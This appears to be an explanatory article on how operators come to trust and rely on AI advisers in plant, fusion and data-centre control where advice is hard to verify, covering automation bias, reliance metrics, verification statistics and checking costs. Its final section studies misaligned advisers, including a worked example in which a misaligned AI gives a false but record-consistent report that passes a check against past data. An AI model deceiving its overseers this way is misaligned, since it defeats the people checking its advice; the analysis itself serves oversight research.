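# Trust in and dependence on AI advisers in technical control tasks whose outcomes are hard to test

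## What an AI adviser in a control task is, and why its advice can be hard to test

An AI adviser is a software system that recommends an action or a diagnosis to a human operator, who must accept it before anything happens. Such systems are now used in plants, laboratories and control rooms for control tasks, in which operators repeatedly adjust a physical system to bring it to a desired state or keep it there. Researchers study when operators follow the advice, when they should, and what happens when it is wrong. To do this, they need a way to check whether a given piece of advice was right, and in many control tasks nobody has one. The consequences of following the advice may appear months later, look just like the effects of something else, or be so rare that an operator could work a whole career without seeing them.

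### Advisers and controllers

*Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) describes a typical adviser, planned for a particle detector at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. At first, the assistant can only read sensor data, alarm histories and documentation. Later versions would propose commands, each with a written justification and a preview of the low-level operations behind it. The operator would have to confirm each command on the control panel. Separate software would then check the state of the equipment and block the command if, for example, an alarm conflicted with it. Under the scheme in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), air-traffic controllers can accept a recommendation as it stands, override it, or change its parameters.

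An automatic controller acts without a person's approval. The clearest cases come from tokamaks, doughnut-shaped machines that hold a very hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. Physics World's *AI keeps fusion plasma in check* describes a controller from DeepMind and the Swiss university EPFL that read the plasma measurements and set the voltages on 19 magnetic coils about 10,000 times a second, too fast for anyone to approve each adjustment. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a controller at the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego forecast a kind of plasma instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead and changed the plasma's shape and the beams that feed it power. A person needs about that long just to notice a light and press a button, which leaves no time to consider the forecast. People shaped this controller's behaviour beforehand, when the team trained it in simulation and smoothed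 out changes too abrupt for the machine.

An AI may be given direct control even when a task is slow enough for people to act on its advice. Google's data-centre cooling software issues new settings only every five minutes, yet it changed from an adviser to a controller. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, say that operators vetted and carried out the 2016 version's recommendations themselves, and complained that this took too much effort and supervision. The 2018 version acts directly, within limits that the operators set, and they can switch it off at any time.

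The change there was in the degree of automation, which is how much of the sensing, diagnosing, deciding and acting the machine does. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes a range from advisories that a human can accept, reject or modify to full AI control, where the human only combines ready-made automatic functions. One plant can also have several layers of automation. In *OperAItor* (2026), a framework for running chemical processes through faults, a software agent sits above eight conventional control loops. It can give a loop a new target, change the production rate or start a spare pump, but it cannot bypass the safety system. Each plan can contain at most three commands and has to pass a validity check. In the paper, a pass means that the plant can carry out the request, not that the request will help.

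### Why nobody may find out whether the advice was good

Suppose an adviser recommends that the operator of a chemical plant raise the temperature of a reactor by ten degrees. The reactor contains a catalyst, a solid that speeds up the reaction. The operator agrees, and within the hour the yield (the share of the feed that becomes product) goes up. If the extra heat also harms the catalyst, the harm will show months later, as a slow decline in yield that could have several causes.

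Heat ages a catalyst by sintering, in which tiny metal particles merge into larger ones and leave less surface for the reaction. Argyle and Bartholomew (2015), in *Heterogeneous Catalyst Deactivation and Regeneration*, describe sintering as slow at moderate temperatures, hard or impossible to reverse, and exponentially faster as the temperature rises. They list activation energies of 30 to 150 kilojoules per mole, which determine how strongly the rate depends on temperature. By the standard rate law, ten extra degrees at 500 °C would then speed up sintering by 6 to 35 percent. A change of that size would not stand out in a day's production figures. For catalysts in a fixed bed, Baerns (2011), in *Catalyst Deactivation*, gives time scales of decay from weeks to years, depending on the type of reactor. Outcome feedback is information about whether a piece of advice was right. Here the operator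 promptly gets such feedback about the yield, but not about the catalyst.

By the time the yield falls, other possible causes have appeared. Argyle and Bartholomew count six mechanisms of catalyst decay, including poisoning by impurities in the feed, fouling by carbon deposits, and crushing of the pellets. Anekwe and Isa (2025), in *Unlocking catalytic longevity*, group much the same mechanisms into five. Some of these causes are hard to detect. At 450 °C, one to ten parts per billion of hydrogen sulphide are enough to cover half of a nickel surface with sulphur, and Argyle and Bartholomew put that concentration at the lower limit of what chemists can measure. It can therefore be hard to tell whether the ten-degree change or a bad batch of feed lowered the yield.

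Operators also raise the temperature to make up for a failing catalyst. *Operability of an Industrial Catalytic Naphtha Reformer* describes this as the practice in reformers, the refinery units that raise the octane number of petrol, where it keeps yields constant over the operating cycle. A steady yield can therefore hide a failing catalyst. High temperatures and worn catalysts will also tend to appear together in the plant's records, whether the heat caused the wear or operators raised the temperature to compensate for it.

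Statisticians call this problem confounding, and it also affects Google's savings, though less severely. Gamble and Gao report that energy efficiency under direct control was 12 percent better than the historical baseline at launch and around 30 percent better nine months later. They measured energy per unit of cooling, which removes some of the difference in load, but a comparison with the past cannot by itself separate the software's effect from that of weather or new equipment. The published numbers are also not enough to tell whether human approval helped. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) gives savings of around 40 percent for the earlier, advisory version, but the later system ran within deliberately narrower limits, which could explain the difference.

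Better records can reduce confounding, but they cannot show what would have happened on this occasion had the operator refused, because the plant has only one reactor and ran it hotter. The same problem is easier to see with the DIII-D controller. When it forecasts an instability and acts, and no instability appears, the data look the same whether the forecast was right or a false alarm. Fusion researchers can at least repeat a discharge many times, with and without the controller, to estimate how often it helps on average. A plant that replaces its catalyst every few years has very few chances to make such comparisons.

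Advice is hard to test when the harm it can cause is rare. If accepting a certain kind of recommendation leads to an accident once in a thousand times, an operator who accepts it a hundred times has about a 90 percent chance of seeing nothing go wrong. Organisations then track a more frequent event instead, and may choose one that is a poor guide to the rare one. In March 2005, explosions and fires at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured another 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) found that a very low rate of personal injuries had misled the company about how safely it ran its processes. Slips and falls are common enough to count, but counting them reveals little about whether a tower will overflow.

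Control-room operators see outcomes only through instruments, even when those outcomes are prompt, frequent and unconfounded. At Texas City, operators pumped flammable liquid into a tower for over three hours while none came out, yet the level indicator showed the level falling. At Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant that partially melted down in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped as steam. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* reports that the control-room instruments indicated that the valve was closed. The panel light actually showed only that the power used to open the valve was off. No instrument measured whether water covered the reactor core, so the staff inferred that it did from the level in another vessel and cut back the emergency cooling. Neither accident involved an AI adviser, but an adviser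 fed by the same sensors would have received the same misleading readings, and an operator who checked its advice against the panel would have found that the two agreed.

### Trust, reliance and the errors between them

Trust is the operator's attitude that the adviser will help reach the goal. Reliance is what the operator does with the advice. The two can easily differ, since an operator may doubt the adviser and still accept the extra ten degrees it recommends because the shift is short of staff. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions and conclude that ratings of trust do not show whether people relied on the advice appropriately.

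An operator over-relies on an adviser by accepting wrong advice and under-relies on it by rejecting right advice. Trust is calibrated when it matches the adviser's reliability in the case at hand, not just on average. For example, an adviser might be excellent in steady running and poor during a start-up. An operator with the same middling trust in both would trust it too little in steady running and too much during the start-up. All of this assumes that the adviser aims at the operator's goal. A misaligned adviser, whose recommendations serve some other end, raises further problems.

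Over-reliance can come about through complacency or automation bias. Complacency is checking an automated aid less than its reliability warrants. Automation bias is the tendency to let the aid's output replace one's own search for information, and it produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation despite available evidence against it. For example, an operator might raise the temperature because the adviser recommended it, even though the pressure drop across the catalyst bed has been climbing for days, a sign of clogging. An omission error is missing a problem, such as a hot spot forming in the bed, because the adviser raised no alert.

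The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found complacency and automation bias in both novices and experts. Complacency appeared when several tasks competed for the operator's attention, and simple practice did not remove it. Automation bias affected teams as well as individuals, and training and instructions did not prevent it. The review predates today's AI advisers by more than a decade, so its findings give reason to expect the same weaknesses in people who use these advisers but do not show that they occur.

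Attention matters partly because it maintains situation awareness, the operator's grasp of the system's present state and where it is heading. An operator who has lost situation awareness has little basis for questioning a recommendation. The crew at Texas City had a false level reading and a display that made it hard to compare inflow with outflow, and they had lost situation awareness without knowing it.

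### Scoring reliance

It is tempting to read a high acceptance rate as a sign of over-reliance. Suppose an adviser is right in 95 cases out of 100 and the operator accepts 95 recommendations. The operator may have accepted every right one and caught all five that were wrong. Or the operator may have accepted all five wrong ones and turned down five that were right. The acceptance rate is the same. In symbols,

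A = p·h + (1 − p)·f

where A is the acceptance rate, p the share of advice that is right, h the share of right advice that the operator accepts, and f the share of wrong advice that the operator accepts, which is the rate of over-reliance. A plant's logs supply A. Where outcomes are hard to test, p is unknown as well as h and f, and one equation will not yield three unknowns.

Counting acceptances also doesn't separate persuasion from coincidence, since the operator may have been about to raise the temperature anyway. Experimenters deal with this by using the judge-advisor framework, in which the participant gives an answer, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two measures that build on it. The switch fraction is how often people change their first answer to adopt the advice. The weight of advice,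 which suits continuous settings, is the distance the person moved from their first answer divided by the distance from that answer to the advice. An operator who would have chosen 500 °C, gets a recommendation of 510 and settles on 507 has given the advice a weight of 0.7, but whether that was too much depends on what the right temperature was.

Researchers need to know the right answer to judge whether reliance on advice is appropriate. Raees and Papangelis set out the eight possible cases and how different views score them. In the traditional view, the score depends only on whether the final answer is right. The appropriateness view, which they credit to Schemmer and colleagues, includes only cases in which either the person or the adviser, but not both, was initially right.

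| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | not scored |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate | not scored |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate | correct AI reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance |
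| right | wrong | right | appropriate | correct self-reliance |
| right | right | wrong | under-reliance | not scored |
| right | right | right | appropriate | not scored |

The appropriateness view yields two rates. Relative AI reliance is how often people who began with a wrong answer switched to the right one after correct advice. Relative self-reliance is how often people who began with the right answer kept it after wrong advice. These rates are better measures than the acceptance rate because someone who agrees with everything gets a perfect score on the first and zero on the second. But they are of little use for judging blame. An operator who followed a wrong recommendation from an adviser with a good record, and had no evidence against it, gets the same score as one who followed it and ignored a climbing pressure reading, though only the second made a commission error.

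Most experience with these measures comes from outside control rooms. In 20 of the 22 experiments, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, and about half of the papers list as a limitation that participants lacked the relevant expertise or had little at stake.

A deeper difficulty is that the experimenter must know the right answer to fill in the second column of the table. Experimenters usually arrange this by choosing tasks with known answers, or by simulating a plant and introducing the fault themselves. The operator who raised the reactor temperature has no known answer to check against, and neither does the manager who might later want to review the decision. Results from tasks with known answers apply to the reactor only if people treat advice they can check much as they treat advice they can't, and that also needs testing. Experimenters can get closer to the operator's situation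 by never telling participants who was right, but someone in the laboratory still knows the answer, while in a working plant there may be no one who does.

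## How trust should form when few outcomes can be checked

An operator who seldom finds out whether advice was right still has to decide how far to trust it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) applies research on trust between people to machines and identifies three kinds of information that this trust can be based on. Performance is what the aid does, including how reliably it has achieved the operator's goals so far. Process is how the aid works and whether its methods suit the present situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the operator is using it for that purpose.

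For the adviser that recommends running the reactor hotter, performance would be the record of its earlier recommendations and their results. Its process would include using a model of reaction rates fitted to this plant. Its purpose might be to maximize output over the catalyst's whole life, or only this week.

### What is left when outcomes are hidden

When outcomes are hidden, the operator cannot see the most important part of the adviser's performance, which is whether its advice leads to good outcomes. The operator can still see that the adviser is consistent and that its recommendations stay within sensible limits, but consistent advice can be consistently wrong.

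Lee and See describe how people fill such gaps by inference. People who see a good record can infer that the methods are sound, and people who understand the methods can estimate how well the aid will perform. Observation normally corrects these inferences, because operators trust the aid less when it doesn't behave as they expected. An operator who cannot see outcomes can still estimate performance from process and purpose, but will get little warning if the estimate is wrong.

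An AI adviser's process is also hard to judge. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, points out that machine learning produces no distinct rules that people can read, and that even developers often do not know which features of a situation their system uses. Users therefore have to learn the system's strengths and limits from experience, but in these tasks they can check few of the outcomes.

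The remaining basis for trust is purpose, which the operator mostly learns about from the manual, the vendor and the training course. In one experiment that Lee and See review, operators who had read a description of what the automation was for began with a high level of trust based on purpose. Research on trust between people suggests that trust based on someone's motives is less fragile than trust based on reliability alone. That is useful between colleagues, but when the operator can't see an adviser's mistakes, it means that trust can stay high whatever the error rate.

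Trust also affects what the operator gets to see. Lee and See treat trust and reliance as a loop, in which people who rely on an aid watch it work and may come to trust it more. People who trust it highly may then monitor it less, so their trust can keep growing even if faults occasionally occur. In the experiments they review, a fault had its largest effect on trust at once and a fading effect afterwards, which a first-order differential equation describes well. The simplest equation of that kind is

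dT/dt = (S − T)/τ

where T is trust, S is the performance that the operator sees, and τ is the time that trust takes to adjust. Trust moves towards S, and S can differ from the performance that the plant gets. If the extra ten degrees raises the yield today and ruins the catalyst by spring, S is high all winter.

Distrust can also reinforce itself, because people who distrust an aid do not use it and so learn little about it. This problem is slightly smaller with an adviser than with an automatic controller. An operator who rejects a recommendation has at least read it, while one who has switched off a pump controller does not see what it would have done, though neither learns what the outcome would have been.

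### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an adviser has made 200 recommendations, the operator has verified every one, and none was wrong. The true error rate could still be above zero. If the adviser errs at a rate e, independently each time, the chance of n right recommendations in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is the value of e at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

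(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, so e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With n = 200, the bound is about 1.5 percent. If the operator can verify only 10 of the 200, n is 10 and the bound is about 26 percent. The other 190 add no evidence, even if they seemed to go well. An adviser that was wrong one time in five would have about an 11 percent chance of passing all ten checks.

These figures hold only if verification always reveals any error. Many checks miss some errors, and if a check finds only half of them, the bound doubles.

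| Checks with no error found | Upper bound if checks find every error | Upper bound if checks find half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 52% |
| 20 | 14% | 28% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.0% |

A worse problem is that the bound holds only if the verified cases are a random sample of all the recommendations, and in a plant they will usually be the ones that are easy to check. The ten that the operator verified may all have concerned feed rates, which change the yield within the hour, while the rest concerned temperatures that age the catalyst. Ten successes with feed rates would then put no bound on the error rate of the temperature advice. The temperature advice may also be worse, because plant records show the effects of temperature changes less clearly and so give an adviser trained on them less to learn from. Endsley also notes that AI performs less well in situations unlike those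 in its training.

The plant could instead pick ten of the 200 at random and pay for whatever tests they need, such as sampling the catalyst. If all ten turned out right, the bound would still be 26 percent, but it would apply to all 200, including the temperature advice.

Judging trust separately for different tasks and times also leaves less evidence for each judgment. Lee and See say that trust has functional specificity when it differs between the parts and modes of a system, and temporal specificity when it follows changes in the system's capability from moment to moment. Both help an operator avoid trusting an adviser during a start-up because it did well in steady running. But if the 200 verified recommendations fall equally into ten kinds, each kind has only 20 behind it, and the bound for each is 14 percent. Past evidence may also stop applying to an AI system that keeps learning.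 Endsley warns that users may not notice when such a system has changed. Last year's clean record then supports trust in this year's version only if the change did no harm.

### When a check is worth its cost

Even when an operator can't fully verify a recommendation, they can usually check it in part before accepting it, such as by looking at the pressure trend or asking a colleague. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on the operator's estimate of the chance that the advice is wrong (p), the chance that the check finds the error if there is one (d), the loss from acting on wrong advice (L), and the time, money and effort the check takes (c).

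Accepting without checking has an expected cost of p × L. Checking costs c, and some errors still get through, so its expected cost is c + p × (1 − d) × L. Checking is cheaper when

p × d × L > c

If following wrong advice causes a loss of 1,000, and a check has a cost of 5 and a 0.5 chance of detecting an error, then checking breaks even when 1 percent of the advice is wrong. This assumes that finding an error avoids the whole loss and that checking never leads the operator to reject good advice. A wary operator who believes that 2 percent of the advice is wrong expects each check to save 10, which exceeds the cost, and so checks. A trusting operator who believes that 0.5 percent is wrong expects to save only 2.5 and does not check.

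Both operators are acting sensibly on what they believe. But if the true error rate is 2 percent, 20 out of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. The wary operator spends 5,000 on checks, finds about ten of the errors and avoids losses of 10,000. The trusting operator saves the 5,000 and bears all 20 losses. If each loss could be traced to a wrong recommendation, the trusting operator would soon see far more than the five errors that a 0.5 percent rate implies. In the reactor, however, the losses appear as a slow decline in yield, which has half a dozen possible causes. The trusting operator finds no errors because there are no checks, so the estimate stays at 0.5 percent and the operator decides against checking again the next day.

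Overestimates of the error rate are therefore easier to correct than underestimates. An operator who starts out slightly too suspicious keeps checking and can lower the estimate. But a run of checks that happen to find no errors can lower it too far. If the true rate is 2 percent, only one check in a hundred turns up an error, so even this operator has about a 37 percent chance of finding none in the first hundred. That might push the estimate below 1 percent, and the operator would then stop checking and learn nothing more about the error rate.

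Too much suspicion can also stop operators from learning, because they can reject the advice without checking it. If following right advice gains 20 over what the operator would have done alone, rejecting everything loses an expected (1 − p) × 20. With the other numbers unchanged, rejection has the smallest expected loss once p passes about 2.9 percent. An operator who believes 5 percent of the advice is wrong therefore rejects all of it unchecked, and may never discover that the true figure is 0.5 percent. In this example, operators keep gathering evidence only if their estimate lies between 1 and 2.9 percent.

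The source of the operator's first estimate therefore matters. An operator who initially considered every error rate equally likely would, by Laplace's rule of succession, estimate the rate at 1/(n + 2) after n verified recommendations with no error. That is about 8 percent after ten and 0.5 percent after 200. The trusting operator's 0.5 percent is reasonable if it rests on 200 verified cases like the one at hand. An operator who holds that estimate after only ten is relying mostly on something else, perhaps the vendor's figures or the adviser's reputation.

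The rule also counts only a check's benefit to the current recommendation, although an error found today would change how the operator treats the next thousand. If the true rate is 2 percent, about 300 checks give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error. The trusting operator would estimate an average loss of 2.5 per check, or 750 in all, but an operator who learned the true rate and began to check would save 5,000 over the following 1,000 recommendations. A plant that expects to use an adviser for years therefore has reason to check more than the simple rule requires, especially at the start.

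### Where attention goes

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* explains operators' failure to check automated advice in terms of attention. An operator with several duties must divide attention among them, and the manual tasks compete for it with the automated task, which seems to get done whether or not anyone watches. The review concludes that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. Whether and when an operator becomes complacent or biased depends on the person, the situation and the automation together.

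Lee and See cite findings that fit this account. People whose only job was to watch the automation caught almost all of its failures, while people who also had other work caught fewer. Very reliable aids also seem to strengthen people's impression that other cues are redundant.

The checking rule could explain some of this. Checking takes time from other work, and that time is worth more when the operator is busy. If an alarm elsewhere in the plant raises its value from 5 to 20, the break-even error rate goes from 1 to 4 percent, and even the wary operator should stop checking for a while. An operator who skips checks for this reason should start again as soon as a recommendation could do serious damage, whereas one whose attention has drifted may not notice that this recommendation is different. The review found that training and instructions did not prevent automation bias. That fits drifting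 attention better than a deliberate choice to save time, since people who were choosing to skip checks could change their minds when told about the risk.

### What happens to the skill of checking

So far we have treated the chance that a check finds an error as fixed, but it depends on what the operator knows. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about industrial process control, gave reasons to expect that knowledge to fade. In a passage quoted in Inner Airmanship's *Isn't it ironic, don't you think* (2018), she wrote that designers may see the operator as unreliable and try to eliminate the job. But designers also make errors, and they leave the operator with the tasks they cannot automate, an arbitrary collection for which they may have provided little support.

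Operators still have to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. Bainbridge observes that taking over requires manual skill to steady the process and cognitive skill to diagnose the fault. In studies she cites, experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly with very few actions, while inexperienced operators made the output swing back and forth around the target. Such skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may handle the process like a beginner. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) adds that people need time to switch from monitoring to controlling. Monitoring is also hard to sustain. According to *Attention-Boosting Protocols*, an essay on keeping watch, Bainbridge pointed to research that put the limit of effective visual monitoring at about half an hour.

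Unlike the automation Bainbridge had in mind, an AI adviser leaves the operator to approve every change and often to make it by hand, so manual skill may last longer. But the operator no longer practises choosing the temperature, which is the skill needed to recognise a bad recommendation. Endsley expects AI to weaken cognitive skills in this way, though she notes that there has been relatively little research on it.

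Under the checking rule, such a loss of skill can make checking no longer worthwhile. Suppose the wary operator's chance of spotting an error falls from 0.5 to 0.2 after a few years of mostly agreeing with the adviser. Each check now saves an expected 0.02 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 4, which is less than it costs. The operator still believes that 2 percent of the advice is wrong, but is now right not to check it. Checking less also gives the operator less practice, so the skill is unlikely to come back by itself.

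Endsley applies Bainbridge's argument to AI. She had earlier proposed an "automation conundrum", in which the more extensive and reliable automation becomes, the less likely the people overseeing it are to notice critical information and the less able they are to take over. A related idea, the lumberjack effect, is that automation improves routine performance but makes rare failures worse, though researchers dispute how widely this holds.

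She lists five ironies of AI. The first, that AI is not yet intelligent enough for many of its intended uses, describes the systems of 2023 and will become outdated as they do. The other four would get worse as AI improved. More adaptive systems are harder to understand, and more capable ones weaken people's habits of compensating for a system's faults. The more intelligent a system is, the harder it is to see its limits and biases. Fluent language also removes cues, such as the source and age of the data, that people use to decide how much confidence a statement deserves.

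Operators can save effort by checking only when something seems off, but to do that they need to know when their own grasp of the situation is poor. In Endsley's analysis of 37 studies, people's ratings of their situation awareness corresponded very poorly with objective measures. In a survey of Tesla drivers that she cites, 46 percent believed the car's autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45 percent reported they had become more complacent.

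A check may also be weak if the operator makes it after reading the recommendation. Endsley says that people anchor on what an AI system proposes and then gather information to agree or disagree with it, which invites confirmation bias. An operator who has just read "raise the temperature by ten degrees" is likely to look first for signs that the reactor can tolerate the increase. In *Five AI paradoxes*, the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's interview for offshore companies, she says that people find it especially hard to keep concentrating on an AI system while it is working well. If its errors are hard to see, it will appear to be working well nearly all the time.

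### When not checking is reasonable

Leaving advice unchecked can still be right. Lee and See mention the psychologist Neville Moray's proposal that operators who seldom look at a reliable aid may be monitoring it optimally, because they weigh the effort of looking against the chance of a failure. Such operators will miss some errors, but that alone does not make them complacent. If the true error rate is 0.5 percent, 200 recommendations contain one error on average, which causes a loss of 1,000. Checking all 200 would also cost 1,000 and would catch the error only half the time.

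To call someone complacent, a researcher needs a standard for how much checking is enough, and the judgment depends on which standard is used. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the most efficient way to divide attention in a simulated flight in which one task is automated. In that model, the best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is, whereas under the rule above, the believed error rate can determine how much checking is enough. Applied to data from an earlier experiment, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently. However, they became more efficient over time, which the paper describes as a poor fit with complacency.

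In a plant, I would give more weight to how the operator came to believe errors were rare, as far as anyone can reconstruct it, than to how often the operator checks for them.

 

An operator whose trust in an adviser rests on 200 verified cases, of the same kind as the current one and from the same version of the adviser, can reasonably accept the next recommendation without checking it. Another operator may also skip the check because nothing has visibly gone wrong in two years of following the adviser's recommendations on catalyst temperature. But nothing would have visibly gone wrong in that time even if much of the advice had been bad, so the lack of visible problems is hardly evidence that the advice is good. This second operator is wrong to skip the check, even if the catalyst turns out to be fine.

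If wrong advice could cause a large enough loss, checking every recommendation can be worthwhile whether or not the adviser has a track record. For a check that costs 5 and works half the time, the break-even error rate drops to one in 100,000 when the possible loss is 1,000,000 rather than 1,000. An operator would need about 300,000 verified recommendations without an error to show that the adviser's error rate is below that. No plant will collect that many for a reactor that changes its settings a few times a day, so the check is worth making every time.

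The person who does the check may also not be the one who bears the loss. The operator spends time on it during a busy shift, while the plant bears the cost of a damaged catalyst months later, perhaps when someone else is in charge. If the operator feels only a tenth of the loss, the break-even error rate rises from 1 to 10 percent, and the operator accepts advice without checking it when the plant would want it checked.

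## How to use advice from a source that may be misaligned

The checking rule in the previous section treated errors as accidents that happen at some average rate. A misaligned adviser's errors may instead fall where the loss is largest or where nobody can check. *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) shows how a person should act on advice under that risk, without assuming anything about the form the misalignment takes.

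### The trust region

In the model, a person has to choose an action without knowing the state of the world, for example whether a pump is about to fail. The person has some private information, such as the sound of the pump, and the adviser has different information. The adviser reports how likely each state is. This report is truthful with a known probability α, called the alignment probability, and otherwise it can be anything.

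The person gives each possible way of using the advice a score,

V = α × (average payoff when reports are truthful) + (1 − α) × (lowest average payoff that any pattern of false reports could cause)

and chooses the way with the highest V. Dworczak and Smolin stress that the second term does not presume a hostile adviser. The person uses the lowest payoff because they cannot rule out any output from a misaligned system.

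Every optimal rule is equivalent to a trust region, which is a connected set of reported beliefs. If a report falls inside the region, the person combines it with their private information by Bayes' rule, as if the adviser were certainly honest. If it falls outside, the person clips it, which means acting as if the adviser had reported the nearest belief on the region's boundary. With two possible states, the region is an interval of probabilities. With more, the nearest belief is the trusted one whose best action would give the person the highest expected payoff if the report were true.

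Taking moderate reports at full value makes sense even when the adviser could be misaligned, because false reports do the most damage when they are extreme. In the worst case, therefore, all of a misaligned adviser's reports lie at or beyond the edge of the region, and moderate reports come only from an honest adviser.

Dworczak and Smolin illustrate this with a doctor who decides whether to send a patient for more tests. The patient is equally likely beforehand to be sick or healthy. The doctor gains 1 for testing a sick patient or sparing a healthy one, and nothing otherwise. The doctor and the AI have separate evidence, and each one's evidence is equally likely to put the chance of sickness anywhere from 0 to 1. When α is above 1/2, the lower end of the trust region is

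m = [√((1 − α)(1 + 2α)) − (1 − α)] / 2α

and the upper end is 1 − m. At α = 0.75 the region runs from 0.36 to 0.64, and at α = 0.95 from 0.17 to 0.83.

When α is 0.75, the upper end lies at 0.64 because that is the average chance of sickness, in the worst case, across all reports above that point. About 68 percent of these reports come from an honest adviser, and the chance of sickness in those cases averages 0.82. The other 32 percent come from a misaligned adviser that has evidence of health, and there the chance averages 0.25. Weighting the two averages by these shares gives 0.64, the value the doctor uses.

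Suppose the doctor estimates a 30 percent chance of sickness from their own evidence, and the AI reports 99 percent. If the doctor took the report at face value, the chance would rise to 98 percent, and they would order the tests. If the doctor clips the report to 64 percent, the chance rises only to 43 percent, and they don't order the tests. With clipping, even the most extreme report leads to tests only if the doctor's own estimate is at least 36 percent.

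The same pattern holds for other problems with two states under two main conditions. The adviser's honest beliefs must be able to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and any extra information must be worth something to the person. (Formally, the best achievable payoff is a strictly convex, twice-differentiable function of the person's belief.) If α is 1/2 or less, the region shrinks to the person's prior belief, and they should ignore the adviser. If α is above 1/2, there is a single best interval, which widens steadily as α rises until it covers every report at α = 1.

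The interval need not be symmetric. If testing the sick matters more than sparing the healthy a test, the interval shifts upwards, so the doctor trusts high reports more and low reports less. By the same reasoning, an operator should trust alarming reports more than reassuring ones if missing a leak is worse than responding to a false alarm.

When there are more than two states, an adviser can be useful at a lower alignment probability. Suppose one of four pumps is faulty, each equally likely, and the operator can inspect only one. A random choice finds the fault 25 percent of the time. An adviser with α = 0.3 finds it 30 percent of the time, even if it names a wrong pump whenever it is misaligned. Dworczak and Smolin show that, if all information is worth something to the person, the minimum alignment probability for useful advice lies between 1/N and 1/2, where N is the number of states.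 The exact minimum depends on how varied the adviser's information is.

### When the operator can only accept or reject

An operator often has just two options, to make the recommended change or to keep the present setting. Dworczak and Smolin find that for a person with two actions and no private information, the best rule is to trust either every report or none, without clipping any.

The threshold depends on two averages. Let v be the expected payoff of the change, compared with keeping the setting, given what the adviser knows. G is the average gain, counting cases with negative v as zero, and L is the average loss, counting cases with positive v as zero. The person should trust every report if

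α > max(L, G) / (L + G)

and none if α is below that value. At exactly that value, both are equally good. The result requires L and G to be positive and unequal, and the adviser's information must never leave the two actions exactly tied.

Suppose that keeping the setting pays 0, while the change pays +1 if it is right and −20 if it is wrong, each equally likely beforehand. The adviser knows which it is. An operator without advice keeps the setting, because the change would lose 9.5 on average. An honest adviser recommends the change in the half of cases where it is right, which is worth 0.5 per decision. The worst possible adviser recommends it in exactly the other half, which costs 10 per decision. Following the advice beats the default in the worst case only if

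0.5α − 10(1 − α) > 0, so α > 20/21

or about 95.2 percent. With the gain fixed at 1 and the odds still even, the threshold moves with the size of the loss as follows.

| Loss if the change is wrong | Alignment probability needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 5 | 83% |
| 20 | 95.2% |
| 100 | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% |

The threshold also rises when the loss is much smaller than the gain. If a wrong change loses only 0.1, the operator would make the change even without advice. The danger is then that the adviser argues against good changes, and the threshold is 91 percent.

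These figures are consistent with the rule for two states, under which any α above 1/2 makes the advice useful, because useful advice can still be too weak to change a particular decision. Suppose α is 0.6 and a misaligned adviser always reports the opposite of the truth. An operator who hears that the change is right should become 60 percent sure of it, up from 50. But an operator who risks 20 to gain 1 needs to be more than 95.2 percent sure, so the advice doesn't affect the decision. It could still help someone choosing a smaller adjustment whose possible loss is closer in size to its gain.

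Even a perfectly aligned adviser can make honest mistakes, so it is worth following here only if it is right more than 20 times in 21 when it recommends the change. If its information is 99 percent accurate, the alignment threshold rises to 96.2 percent. With a fully informed adviser, an independent check that catches half of the wrong recommendations halves the expected loss and lowers the threshold to 91 percent, not counting the resources the check uses.

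Dworczak and Smolin suggest that organisations decide in advance which outputs people may use directly, and automatically clip more extreme ones or send them for further tests, a second reading or explicit sign-off. A plant could let operators accept temperature steps of up to five degrees and send larger ones to an engineer. But the theorem is about reported probabilities, so it does not show that five degrees, or any fixed limit on the step, is right.

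### False advice that agrees with the records

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) shows how a misaligned adviser's false claims can pass a check against past data. In its example, a hospital knows that a risky treatment works for 40 percent of patients. The hospital gains 1 for each patient it treats correctly and loses 1 for each it treats wrongly. Without more information, it should treat nobody, since treating everyone would lose 0.2 per patient.

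The hospital then gives an AI a new attribute that splits the patients into groups of 40 and 60 percent, and asks how the attribute relates to success. Suppose the treatment works for everyone in the smaller group and nobody in the larger. An aligned AI reports this, and the hospital gains 0.4 per patient. A misaligned AI can instead report that the treatment works for nobody in the smaller group and two-thirds of the larger. Two-thirds of 60 percent is 40 percent, so this report also matches the hospital's records. The hospital then treats the larger group, helps no one and loses 0.6 per patient.

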